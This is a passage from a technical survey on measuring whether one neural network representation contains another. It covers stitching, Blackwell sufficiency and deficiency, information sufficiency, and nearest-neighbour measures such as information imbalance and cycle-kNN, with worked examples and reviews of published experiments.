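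This problem disappears if Z₂ determines the correct answer for every input. A perfect stitch then means that Z₁ determines it too, so Z₂ adds no information about the answer. On tasks where the receiver makes many errors, a perfect stitch is weaker evidence that the sender contains the receiver's information.

For a limited set S of stitching maps, Almudévar and Ortega prove that the loss gap equals a form of conditional usable information:

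I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = max(0, inf_{s∈S} L(h₂ ∘ s on Z₁) − L(h₂ on Z₂))

The family V contains h₂ and every combination of h₂ with a map in S. Each function in V reads either Z₁ or Z₂, never both. The formula therefore gives zero for the ears and tails, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' probe, which reads both, would find the missing 0.21 bits. A stitching penalty is a good measure of whether one representation can replace another, but a joint probe is better for finding out whether the replaced representation had any information to add.

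The measured similarity depends on both the family of functions allowed and the task. Enlarging the family can raise the similarity but never lower it, and two models that are equivalent on a detailed task are also equivalent on any coarser one. Models that differ on species must therefore also differ on breed, but models that are equivalent on species may still differ on breed.

### Evidence from 12,459 pairs of layers

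Almudévar and Ortega compared 58 image models covering 14 architectures and six datasets. For each pair of layers, they trained stitching maps in both directions. They scored each direction by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by that of the receiver alone.

The difference between the two directions was most often close to zero, probably because many pairs came from neighbouring depths. But the distribution had heavy tails, so large differences were fairly common. Training only one stitch per pair would often have missed a failure in the other direction. For an overall score, Almudévar and Ortega take the lower of the two directions' scores. This prevents a one-way match from looking like equivalence, but it also hides which representation contained more, so detecting finer concepts requires both scores.

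To compare fine and coarse tasks on CIFAR-100, Almudévar and Ortega kept the same frozen networks and trained new linear output layers for the 20 broad classes. In rare cases the coarse score was lower than the fine one, which they attribute to noise in training.

Exceptions can also occur because an accuracy ratio does not show which mistakes a network makes. Suppose a receiver names the right breed for 80% of photographs and always gets the species right. A sender that also names the right breed for 80%, but mistakes dogs for cats in the rest, has a ratio of 1 on breed and only 0.8 on species. The theorem rules this out for networks that contain the same information, but not for networks that only have equal accuracy.

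They also compared three common similarity indices with a reconstruction score, which is the R² for predicting one representation from another using only rotation and rescaling. Across pairs of layers, this score explained more of the variation in CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912) than in SVCCA (0.650). They suggest that it explains less for SVCCA because SVCCA discards low-variance directions. Another reason may be that CCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map, not just rotation and rescaling.

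Almudévar and Ortega conclude that the indices act as estimates of usable information for particular families. This does not make them directional. For layers of equal width, the best rotation and rescaling gives

R²(A→B) = R²(B→A) = ‖AᵀB‖\*² / (‖A‖²‖B‖²)

where ‖·‖\* is again the sum of singular values. The high correlations show that CKA and RSA follow another symmetric score, not that they can detect containment.

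Layers that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly nearly always stitched well, keeping over 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Many layers with low reconstruction scores also stitched well. This is expected because stitching requires only the information relevant to the task, while reconstruction requires all the information in the layer being reconstructed.

The experiments covered only supervised image models. Almudévar and Ortega compared fully connected networks with each other and convolutional networks with each other, but calculated the correlations with CKA, RSA and SVCCA only for the fully connected networks. They tested no transformers, so it is unknown how often stitching would be asymmetric between language models.

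### Which family to choose

The main objection to a large predictive family is that the stitching map may compute the concept itself. In the two-bit example, no unit in A responds to the product, and the map's two hidden units compute it. A map as large as an image classifier could even turn raw pixels into the activations of any image network. The pixels would then count as finer than every network, which is true under the exact definition but does not show what each network has learned.

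Bansal and colleagues limit this problem by choosing a map that resembles one of the network's own layers, so that the stitched network has the same kind of architecture as the original. They also use an untrained sender as a control. If it stitches as well as a trained one, the result must come from the map and the receiver. In their tests the penalty for an untrained sender was high at later layers but low at early ones, so a good stitch between early layers is weak evidence of shared learning. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning by the map.

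The receiver should stay frozen because trained and untrained senders could become indistinguishable when Bansal and colleagues retrained its layers along with the stitching layer. By contrast, enlarging the stitching convolution from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 had little effect on the error when they stitched two trained networks together.

Very small families have the opposite weakness. A linear map cannot compute the product of two bits, so a linear test would miss a distinction that A determines exactly. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or complex, and they treat the family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. A linear family, for example, is the right choice for testing whether a linear classifier could use the concept, but not for testing whether the information is there at all.

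A claim that A is strictly finer than B has two parts, which are best tested with different families of maps. The first, that A contains B, is most convincing when shown with a small family, because a linear map has little power to compute B's concepts itself. If a linear map succeeds, every family that includes the linear maps will too. The second, that B does not contain A, is most convincing when shown with a large family, because if deep networks cannot recover A from B, no smaller family they include can either.

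Suppose a linear map recovers B from A, but no network in a much larger family can recover A from B. Because adding maps can only raise similarity, A is strictly finer than B for every family between the two. This result is much stronger than one that uses only linear maps in both directions. For example, T passes the linear test against A but fails this one, because a network with four hidden units recovers T from A.

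A failed prediction may show only that the researcher had too little data or trained the network badly. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples, but their error bound grows with the complexity of the family of predictors. For linear predictions with bounded inputs and weights, the bound shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. Klabunde and colleagues add that training a stitching map introduces randomness, so results can vary between runs.

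No experiment can show that an asymmetry between two language models would persist under every larger family of maps, because an observer with unlimited computation could recover either model's activations from the other's. Anyone who calls model A strictly finer than model B should therefore name the smallest family that recovered B's activations from A's and the largest family that failed to recover A's from B's.

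## Sufficiency and deficiency: simulating one representation from another

Stitching compares two networks on one task at a time. In the mid-twentieth century, statisticians developed a theory for comparing experiments on every task at once. An experiment here is a procedure whose random outcome depends on an unknown state of the world. A representation fits this definition if we treat the input as the state and the activations as the outcome.

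Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the decision and its stakes, a decision maker can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell connected this definition with simulation.

### Simulation and error on every task

A is sufficient for B if some random process, applied to A's output, reproduces the distribution of B's output for every input. The process may read only A's output, because if it could also read the input, it could run B and ignore A.

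For two networks without randomness, A is sufficient for B exactly when B = g(A), which is the earlier definition of "finer". The random process matters when B is noisy. For example, suppose F has one unit for each of four breeds, C has one unit for dogs and one for cats, and a noisy version of C gives the wrong species for a random tenth of photographs. No function of F's output behaves like this, because F's output is always the same for the same photograph. But F is still sufficient for the noisy C, because we can read the species from F and randomly swap it one time in ten.

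Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it is always more informative, but he could prove the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Darrin and colleagues restate the theorem for embedders: A is sufficient for B exactly when, on every classification task, the best classifier using A's embeddings makes no more errors than the best one using B's.

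Since C = g(F), we can apply g to F and then use any classifier designed for C, so F's error is never higher than C's. But C is not sufficient for F, so the theorem implies that C does worse on at least one task. One such task is naming the breed, where the best classifier that reads C is wrong half the time and the best one that reads F is never wrong.

If B cannot be simulated from A, there is always a task of this kind, on which B beats anything available from A. With finitely many inputs and outputs, the behaviours that can be simulated from A form a convex set, because choosing at random between two simulators gives another simulator. If B's behaviour lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the two. The surface has one coefficient for each pair of input and output, and these coefficients are the payoffs of the task.

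*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) models learners who interpret signals with the concepts they have acquired. In this model, if one learner has all of another's concepts, the first learner's interpretation of a signal is sufficient for the second's.

### Why more mutual information is not enough

A weaker condition than sufficiency is that I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y;B) for every possible label Y, where I is mutual information. Information theorists call this the "less noisy" order. Sufficiency implies it, because processing A's output can't add information about Y, but the converse is false.

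Suppose dogs and cats are equally common and two noisy units report the species in each photograph. Unit A is blank for a random 30% of photographs and right for the rest. Unit B always responds but is wrong for a random 10%. A carries 0.70 bits about the species and B carries 0.53. But someone who reads A has to guess when it is blank, and so is wrong on 15% of photographs, while someone who reads B is wrong on 10%.

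A therefore cannot simulate B. In general, if B is wrong with probability p, a unit like A can simulate it only if A is blank at most 2p of the time, which is 20% here. A carries at least as much information as B about every label if it is blank at most 4p(1 − p) of the time, or 36%. The gap between these thresholds appears in *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (2026), which uses the less noisy order because sufficiency is sometimes too strong a condition. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses a related order that compares only information about the input itself. This order doesn't imply sufficiency either.

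B cannot simulate A, because A is never wrong when it responds and no response from B gives that certainty. The two units are therefore incomparable, even though they detect the same single concept.

Two representations are usually incomparable because simulation has to be exact. Blackwell gave an example with three states, which can be restated with animals. Suppose a unit switches on with probability 0 for spaniels, ½ for terriers and 1 for tabbies. A simulator responds with probability s when the unit is off and t when it is on, where s and t can be set freely. Its response probabilities for the three animals are then s, (s + t)/2 and t. It can match a unit with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but not one with 0.25, 0.51 and 0.75, because 0.51 is not the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.75.

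Darrin and colleagues describe a similar case with two Gaussian measurements of the same quantity, one noisier than the other by a fixed ratio. If the noise levels are known, adding noise to the more precise measurement simulates the other. If they are unknown, nobody can tell how much noise to add, so the two measurements are incomparable.

### Deficiency: how far a simulation falls short

The order says only whether one source beats another on every task. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes this complaint about Blackwell's order for calibrated predictors, where it gives no amount even for the pairs it can rank. In 1964 Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency, which gives an amount for every pair. In the version that Darrin and colleagues use,

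δ(A→B) = inf_M E‖M∘P_A − P_B‖_TV

P_A and P_B are the distributions of the two outputs for a given input, M is a simulator that reads A's output, and E averages over inputs. The total variation distance, ‖·‖_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If δ(A→B) = 0, A is sufficient for B.

F can simulate C exactly, so δ(F→C) = 0. C encodes a spaniel only as a dog, so the best simulator of F outputs the spaniel code half the time and the terrier code the other half. The real F always outputs the spaniel code, so δ(C→F) = ½. For the two noisy units, δ(A→B) = 0.05 and δ(B→A) = 0.07. Both values are above zero because the units are incomparable, but they are small because each unit can nearly simulate the other.

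A small deficiency gives a guarantee about every classification task:

error(A) ≤ error(B) + δ(A→B)

The bound holds because one can simulate B from A and apply B's best classifier, and the imperfect simulation adds at most δ(A→B) to the error. The error increases by exactly this amount in both examples. C's error on breeds is ½ higher than F's, and A's error on species is 0.05 higher than B's.

Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves that deficiency equals the largest shortfall over all decision problems, after adjusting for the size of the stakes. The result also covers a decision maker who has several sources and picks one after learning the problem, much like someone who can read any one layer of a network. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes that deficiencies obey the triangle inequality, so the error along a chain of simulations is at most the sum of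 the errors at each step. If A simulates B with error 0.02 and B simulates E with error 0.03, A can simulate E with an error of at most 0.05.

Averaging over inputs can hide a rare concept. Suppose B has an alarm unit that switches on for one photograph in a thousand, and nothing in A distinguishes those photographs from the rest. A simulator that never switches the alarm on has an average error of only 0.001. *Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) follows the classical definition, which takes the worst case over states instead of the average. If every photograph counts as a state, the deficiency is ½, because the simulator has to treat those photographs and the ordinary ones alike. The worst case is therefore better for finding rare but dangerous distinctions, although it is harder to estimate from a sample.

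### Why exact deficiency fails for ordinary networks

Most networks are deterministic, so B produces a single output for a given input with probability 1. Suppose a map from A predicts that one of B's activations is 0.701, and the true value is 0.700. The event "exactly 0.700" has probability 1 for the real network and 0 for the simulated one, so the total variation distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the map had predicted 50. Spreading the prediction over a range of values doesn't help, because a smooth distribution gives probability 0 to any single point.

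A map that is slightly wrong on every input therefore gets the worst possible score, and the guarantee becomes error(A) ≤ error(B) + 1, which is true of any two networks. But if the simulator can be any function, the injectivity problem returns, and a lookup table that is useless in practice brings the deficiency to 0 in both directions.

Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, also observe that models rarely reach zero deficiency under total variation, which can be large even when the simulated representations lie close to the real ones. Researchers therefore replace it with a measure that is small when the two are close. Akdemir trains simulators to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under the two distributions, but concedes that the guarantees then depend on whether the family of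 simulators tried includes the best one.

### Information sufficiency

The substitute that Darrin and colleagues propose, information sufficiency, measures how much A reduces uncertainty about B:

I_S(A→B) = inf_f E[−log f(B)] − inf_M E[−log M(B|A)]

Here f is a probability density for B's activations that ignores A, and M is a density that may depend on A. This is a form of usable information in which the target is the whole of B instead of a label. They estimate it in three steps:

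1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to B's activations. They used eight components for text and four for molecules.
2. Train a small network that reads A's activations for an input and outputs the centres, widths and weights of a new mixture for B's activations.
3. Subtract the average loss in the second step from the average loss in the first, and divide by the number of dimensions in B.

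Without the division, the scores mostly follow the size of the target, because an embedding with more dimensions has more uncertainty to reduce.

This score penalizes small errors in predicting B from A only slightly. In the simplest case, with one Gaussian, a linear map and one dimension, the score in bits is −½ log₂(1 − R²). An R² of 0.99 gives 3.3 bits and an R² of 0.999 gives 5.0. The score has no maximum, so no value by itself shows that A contains B.

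Like an average R², the score can also be high when the source lacks one of B's concepts, and such a source can score higher than one that lacks none. If B has 100 independent dimensions, a source that predicts 99 of them with an R² of 0.999 but cannot predict the last scores 4.9 bits per dimension, while a source that predicts all 100 with an R² of 0.99 scores 3.3.

### Ranking models without labels

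Darrin and colleagues designed the score to pick promising embedders before anyone tests them on labelled tasks. They computed it for every ordered pair in a pool of models and ranked the models by their median score as the source. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average performance over 56 language datasets and 0.94 with average performance over 31 molecular tasks, such as predicting a drug's absorption or toxicity.

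A simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking models by the squared error of a network trained to predict the other embeddings gave correlations of 0.84 for language and 0.90 for molecules, ignoring the sign. Ranking them by number of dimensions gave 0.62 for language. Much of the result therefore seems to come from the general idea that good embeddings predict other embeddings, and less from the link to deficiency.

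The ranking also depends on the pool of models. When the pool is small, a source that resembles the others ranks higher by the median. For text, the correlation reached 0.8 only with about 15 models, whereas for molecules a few were enough.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, found that the Gaussian-mixture version can fail badly on newer models. They tested eight embedders, six of which had at least 3,584 dimensions, on 11 datasets released after the models' training data ended. With mixtures, the average rank correlation was −0.12. It rose to 0.69 when they replaced the mixtures with normalizing flows, networks that transform a complicated distribution into a simple one by invertible steps and so give an exact density. A ranking of eight models is a coarse test, but the difference is large enough to make mixture-based scores doubtful for embeddings of this size. The flow compresses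 the source to 64 numbers before using it, so it could easily lose a fine distinction in A.

A high median does not show that a model contains any particular partner, because a model that predicts 20 of 33 partners well has a high median however badly it predicts the other 13. The median also leaves out how well the partners predict the model, and a model is strictly finer than a partner only if the partner does not also predict it well.

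The individual pairs are more relevant. Among the molecular embedders, two that Darrin and colleagues took from work on 3D structure predicted many other models well but were among the hardest to predict. They were better at predicting two models that read flat molecular graphs than those models were at predicting them, even though the flat-graph models had been trained to share information with 3D structures. One would expect this pattern if the 3D models were finer, but the scores do not show that the 3D models contain everything in the others.

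### Comparing the two directions for one pair

If the densities could take any form, I_S(A→B) and I_S(B→A) before the division would both equal the mutual information between A and B, which is symmetric. A difference between them therefore reflects the limits of the estimator as well as any real difference in content, so finding I_S(A→B) > I_S(B→A) is not enough to conclude that A is finer than B.

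Dividing by the target's dimension also adds an asymmetry. Suppose A has 4,096 dimensions, B has 384, and they share 400 bits. The score is 1.04 from A to B and 0.10 from B to A, whether or not A contains B. This matters little when ranking sources, because they all have nearly the same targets, but it distorts comparisons between the two directions of a single pair, because their targets differ.

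Fosse and colleagues tested the comparison on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained small transformers on random sequences of symbols, then fine-tuned each one to check the first symbol, the last symbol, or both. The combined task includes the other two, so the model trained on it should be the better source.

| Source | Target: first symbol | Target: both | Target: last symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
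| First symbol | 0.736 | 0.236 | 0.130 |
| Both | 0.188 | 0.842 | 0.175 |
| Last symbol | 0.123 | 0.223 | 0.715 |

Comparing two sources on the same target gave the right order. The combined model predicted the first-symbol model better than the last-symbol model did (0.188 against 0.123). But the order was wrong when comparing the two directions of a pair, since the first-symbol model predicted the combined model with a score of 0.236, against 0.188 in the reverse direction. By the rule that Fosse and colleagues apply elsewhere, this result would mean that the simpler task includes the harder one.

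They attribute the reversal to the combined model's higher entropy, which raises every score with that model as the target. This can't be the whole explanation, because dividing each score by the target's score for predicting itself should correct for much of the effect, yet the order is still wrong. The normalized score is 0.28 from the first-symbol model to the combined model and 0.26 in reverse.

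A second reason may be that a model whose task includes another model's task doesn't have to include that model's representation. The combined model has to compute whether the first symbol matches, but it doesn't have to reproduce everything else in the first-symbol model's activations. Its score of 0.188 is far below the first-symbol model's score of 0.736 on itself, so there is little sign that it contains that model's representation at all.

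On larger language models, the same rule mostly recovered the order linguists would expect, with syntax at the bottom and summarisation at the top. But the scores for syntax and for identifying who did what to whom were so close in both directions that Fosse and colleagues question whether the difference is significant.

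## Comparing nearest neighbours: information imbalance and cycle-kNN

Linear prediction, stitching and information sufficiency all require training a map from one representation to the other. Comparing nearest neighbours gives a directional measure without training. If A is finer than B, inputs close in A should also be close in B, but inputs close in B may be far apart in A.

### Information imbalance

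Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, turned this idea into a score called information imbalance. They used it mainly to pick informative variables from scientific datasets. For example, it helped them cut a description of carbon structures from 324 numbers to 16 and still predict the forces between atoms accurately. The score takes three steps:

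1. For each of the N inputs, find its nearest neighbour in A.
2. Rank all the other inputs by their distance from that input in B, and note the neighbour's rank, where 1 is the closest.
3. Average these ranks over all inputs and multiply by 2/N.

In symbols,

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) ⟨r_B | r_A = 1⟩

where r_A and r_B are the ranks in the two representations and ⟨·⟩ is an average. If the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B, every rank is 1 and the score is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large sample. If A and B are unrelated, the ranks average N/2 and the score is about 1. A low score therefore means good prediction, the opposite of R².

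Suppose A records two properties of each input and B records only the first, so that A is strictly finer. With six inputs, both scores are easy to work out by hand:

| Input | A | B | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | b | 1 | b | 1 |
| b | (2, 0) | 2 | a | 2 | c | 4 |
| c | (3, 9) | 3 | d | 2 | b | 2 |
| d | (5, 9) | 5 | c | 2 | e | 2 |
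| e | (6, 0) | 6 | f | 2 | d | 4 |
| f | (8, 0) | 8 | e | 1 | e | 1 |

The ranks in B add up to 10, so Δ(A→B) = (2/6)(10/6) = 0.56. The ranks in A add up to 14, so Δ(B→A) = 0.78. As expected, A predicts B better than B predicts A. Inputs b and e contribute most to Δ(B→A), because their nearest neighbours in B are far away on the second property. Δ(A→B) is well above 0 partly because the lowest possible score for six inputs is 0.33. If many more inputs filled the plane, Δ(A→B) would fall towards 0, while Δ(B→A) would level off above 0.

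The score works for non-linear relations because it depends only on whether inputs that are close in one representation are also close in the other. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear map between x and x² explains none of the variance in either direction. But as the number of inputs grows, Δ(x→x²) approaches 0 and Δ(x²→x) approaches 2/3, which shows that x determines x² but not the reverse.

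*A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (2025) proves a stronger result for a related coefficient: with enough data, it reaches 1 exactly when the target is a function of the source, which is the definition of "finer". Information imbalance has a looser theoretical basis. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh et al., 2025) studies an inequality under which imbalance can be low only if distances in A carry a lot of information about distances in B. The bound is tight for closely matched representations but loose for unrelated ones, where it gives 0.74 and the actual score is 1.

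### The imbalance plane

Glielmo and colleagues plot Δ(A→B) against Δ(B→A), so that each pair of representations is one point in a plane. They divide the plane into four regions and illustrate them with normally distributed data:

| Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Relationship | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Equivalent | (x, y, z) and (x, y), where z hardly varies |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Independent | x and y |
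| In between | About the same | Each has shared and separate content | (x, y, z) and (y, z, w) |
| Near 0 | Clearly higher | A contains B | (x, y, z) and x |

In the second and third rows, A and B are incomparable under the formal definition. The last row also covers the reverse case, where B contains A. As with R², a gap between the two scores is not enough to show containment.

Some researchers average the two scores. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) does so because most of its scores were symmetric and around 0.5. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the average from 1 to get a symmetric similarity. Like the sum of the two conditional entropies, such an average discards the direction, so it cannot show which representation is finer.

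### Language and image models

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, first tested the score on artificial data. They drew vectors X with ten independent normal components and computed Y = BX + noise, using matrices B that preserved between one and ten directions of X. Δ(X→Y) was clearly lower than Δ(Y→X). CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap (the proportion of nearest neighbours that two representations share) tracked the overall loss of similarity but could not show that X was more informative than Y.

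They then gave the same English sentences to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and Llama3-8b, which has 8 billion. They averaged each model's activations over the last 20 tokens and compared layers at similar relative depths. Around the middle of the networks, each model predicted the other about equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama3-8b much better than the reverse, as we would expect if the larger model had finer concepts.

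The result depends on which layers are compared, though. Within a single model, late layers predicted early layers better than early layers predicted late ones. Acevedo and colleagues also compared Llama3-8b's last layer with every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Llama3-8b's last layer predicted roughly the first half of DeepSeek-V3's layers better than they predicted it, and the direction reversed for the later layers.

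Late layers score as more informative even though no layer can add information that the previous layer lacked. This limit doesn't apply to averages over 20 tokens, because the network moves information between tokens. The score also depends on which distinctions have a large effect on distances, and training can make a distinction more prominent in later layers without adding it.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing sentence types. Representations of sentences with subordinate clauses generally predicted those of matching sentences with simpler, coordinated clauses better than the reverse, though one model was an exception. Centre-embedded sentences and simpler right-branching ones showed no such asymmetry.

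For images, Acevedo and colleagues used photographs from Flickr30k, each with five human captions. DeepSeek-V3 processed the captions and the image model DINOv2 processed the photographs. The lowest imbalance was about 0.10 from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2 and 0.30 in the other direction. A score of 0.10 means the photograph with the most similar caption was, on average, among the closest 5% of photographs in DINOv2. With mismatched captions, the score rose to about 1.

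### Label noise and models of matter

To study how wrong labels affect a network's hidden layer, Umar and colleagues trained small networks of various widths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, replacing some labels with random ones. They then computed the information imbalance on 2,000 test images. In the narrowest networks, hidden layers trained on noisy labels were slightly more informative than those trained on clean labels. Once the networks had more parameters than training examples, the layers trained on clean labels were more informative. In the widest networks, the imbalance approached 0 in both directions.

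The study also tested whether the more informative representation is more useful. It compared hidden layers trained on entirely random labels with untrained layers, which kept their random initial weights. When the networks had 20 or 30 times as many parameters as training examples, the untrained layers became more informative than the trained ones as the networks and datasets grew. Classifiers that used the untrained layers were also more accurate. With only five times as many parameters, the imbalance had no clear direction, even though the untrained layers' accuracy advantage was larger. The difference in information imbalance is therefore a poor guide to the difference in accuracy.

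Another of their measurements is a good test of the score because the right answer is known. The last step of a classifier computes one output per class from the hidden layer, so the hidden layer determines these outputs exactly. The imbalance from the hidden layer to the outputs was close to 0 with clean labels but clearly above 0 with noisy labels, even in very wide networks. Umar and colleagues interpret this as information loss, but the hidden layer still contained all the information in the outputs. More likely, the outputs depended on directions that had little effect on distances in the hidden layer. A high Δ(A→B) therefore doesn't prove that A lacks any of B's distinctions.

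The choice of inputs can also change the result, as Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Their 59 models include predictors of atomic energies and forces, protein models and general language models. On inorganic materials similar to the training data of most of the atomic models, many pairs, especially of weaker models, lay towards the independent corner of the imbalance plane. On large molecules unlike that training data, nearly all pairs moved towards the equivalent corner.

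Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models collapse onto a shared, information-poor representation when the inputs are unfamiliar. The imbalance supports only the claim that the representation is shared, since two rich representations that matched would also be in the equivalent corner. The evidence that the shared representation is poor comes from larger errors in predicting energy. A version of CKA restricted to shared nearest neighbours gave the opposite order, with higher alignment on the familiar materials. The positions in the plane also shifted towards independence when the researchers used more neighbours per input.

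### Cycle-kNN

Cycle-kNN compares two representations by searching for neighbours in one and then in the other. To compute cycle(A→B), we find an input's k nearest neighbours in B, and then the k nearest neighbours of each of those in A. The score is the share of inputs for which the second search finds the original input. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists cycle-kNN next to the better-known mutual kNN, which counts shared neighbours and is symmetric.

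*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* was the first paper to analyse the asymmetry of cycle-kNN. It compares 58 models of text, images and 3D point clouds, using k = 10 and 1,024 matched examples for each comparison. For each pair of models, it reports the best score over all pairs of layers.

| Models (A, B) | cycle(A→B) | cycle(B→A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud, language | 0.628 | 0.598 | +0.030 |
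| Image, language | 0.577 | 0.566 | +0.010 |
| Point cloud, image | 0.720 | 0.674 | +0.046 |

The gap between image and language models is small compared with the standard deviation across pairs of models, which is about 0.07, but it is positive for 83% of the 638 pairs. The paper infers that language representations have more coherent neighbourhoods, so a first step in language is more likely to reach related inputs. It does not claim that language representations contain the others.

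In artificial data, the gap grew as one of two matched representations became more spread out than the other. The paper attributes this to density, but multiplying all activations by ten would spread them out without changing any point's nearest neighbours. The experiments spread out the second representation by adding noise, so noise is the more likely cause.

The gap between the two scores is weak evidence about containment, because each successful round trip in one direction corresponds to one in the other. Suppose input j is a neighbour of i in B, and i is a neighbour of j in A. This gives i a successful round trip in cycle(A→B). Starting from j, the same two links give j a successful round trip in cycle(B→A). The number of successful round trips is therefore the same in both directions, and the scores can differ only if those trips are spread over more starting inputs in one direction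 than in the other.

The paper's example, two lists of six numbers with k = 2, illustrates this. Each direction has six successful routes, but they belong to five inputs in one direction and three in the other, so the scores are 5/6 and 3/6. No number occurs twice in either list, so each list determines the other and neither is strictly finer. In the earlier table, A is strictly finer than B, but cycle-kNN with k = 2 equals 1 in both directions for the six inputs.

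Uneven neighbourhoods could therefore produce the reported gap. A caption that is not among the nearest neighbours of any other caption can never complete a trip that returns through the language model, so such captions lower cycle(language→image). The paper also reports a significant gap at k = 1, where it proves that the two scores must be equal unless some distances are tied. Part of the gap may come from ties or from how the scores were computed.

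### Two readings of the gap between language and vision

Both measures favour language over vision, but the researchers interpret their results in nearly opposite ways:

| | Information imbalance | Cycle-kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.10 from language to vision, 0.30 in reverse | 0.577 from vision to language, 0.566 in reverse |
| Interpretation | Language representations are richer and predict visual ones | Language representations are more compact, with more coherent neighbourhoods |
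| Implication for "finer" | Language may be finer | None, though compression could make language coarser |

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* attributes the compactness of language to compression, which discards details. A compressed representation would normally be coarser, but Acevedo and colleagues regard the language representation as more informative.

The imbalance results are better evidence about containment because they measure prediction directly, but a few sentences about a photograph cannot describe everything visible in it. DeepSeek-V3 could reach a score of 0.10 by placing similar scenes near each other, without containing everything that DINOv2 represents about them. The higher reverse score may mean that DINOv2 lacks distinctions found in the captions, or that its nearest neighbours depend partly on visual details that the captions omit. In the second case, DINOv2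 would have distinctions that DeepSeek-V3 lacks.

### Thin axes, extra directions and clusters

Comparing nearest neighbours is least reliable when a fine distinction has little effect on distance. Glielmo and colleagues' first example has three normally distributed coordinates, x, y and z, with z varying a tenth as much as the other two. The full representation (x, y, z) is strictly finer than (x, y), but the imbalance plane shows them as practically equivalent.

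More data does not solve this. If the standard deviation of z is a small fraction s of those of x and y, Δ(xy→xyz) approaches about 0.55s² as the sample grows. For s = 0.1 this is 0.0055, barely above 0.002, the lowest possible score for 1,000 inputs. Even if z separated safe requests from dangerous ones, a researcher would probably conclude from these scores that neither representation was finer.

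Rescaling the coordinates can make z visible. *A new measure of dependence* (2025) warns that changing a variable's scale can substantially change which inputs are neighbours. *On a rank-based Azadkia-Chatterjee correlation coefficient* (2024) avoids the problem by replacing each coordinate's values with their ranks before finding neighbours. But ranking gives noisy coordinates as much weight as useful ones, and in a network the result would depend on the rotation of the representation.

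Extra directions can also hide containment. Suppose A has 1,000 independent directions of equal variance and B has ten of them. A linear map predicts B from A perfectly, but a nearest neighbour in A depends mostly on the other 990 directions. With 2,500 inputs, Δ(A→B) is about 0.8, so A looks almost unrelated to B. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) makes the more general point that neighbours become uninformative when data are noisy and most features are irrelevant.

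The gap between the two scores can also disappear in high dimensions. When Acevedo and colleagues compared a random vector of 100,000 components with a part of it, the two imbalances were nearly equal. With so many components, distances in the two representations behave like a pair of correlated normal variables, which predict each other equally well. The problem may be milder in practice, because trained networks usually vary along far fewer directions than they have units. Edamadaka and colleagues, for example, estimated only about 5 to 10 effective dimensions for their materials and molecules.

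Clusters cause a different problem. Suppose we add tiny random offsets to the earlier representations F (breed) and C (dog or cat). A spaniel's nearest neighbour in F is another spaniel. In C, only the offsets determine where this neighbour ranks among all the dogs, so its average rank is N/4. Therefore Δ(F→C) = 0.5, although F determines the species perfectly. The reverse score is 0.75, so the comparison correctly identifies F as the finer representation, but it doesn't show that F fully contains C's distinction between dogs and cats.

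Removing the offsets leaves many distances tied. If all tied inputs receive the best rank in their tie, the scores become 0 and 0.25, which again show the containment. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) finds such ties more often in discrete codes than in trained networks, so with real activations a researcher would first have to round off the offsets or group similar inputs.

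Scores can also depend on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of images per class from 1 to 49 and found that mutual kNN with a fixed k fell, while CKA and RSA stayed stable. Mutual kNN was also stable when k grew in proportion to the sample. Cycle-kNN with a fixed k is probably sensitive in the same way, so scores from samples of different sizes are hard to compare.

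One can also adjust the distance in A to predict B as well as possible, using a differentiable version of the score like the one in *Non-parametric Causal Discovery for EU Allowances Returns Through the Information Imbalance* (2025). This adjustment could give more weight to a thin axis and less to irrelevant directions, but the comparison would then require training again, and its result would depend on which distances the researcher allowed.

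## Comparing models feature by feature

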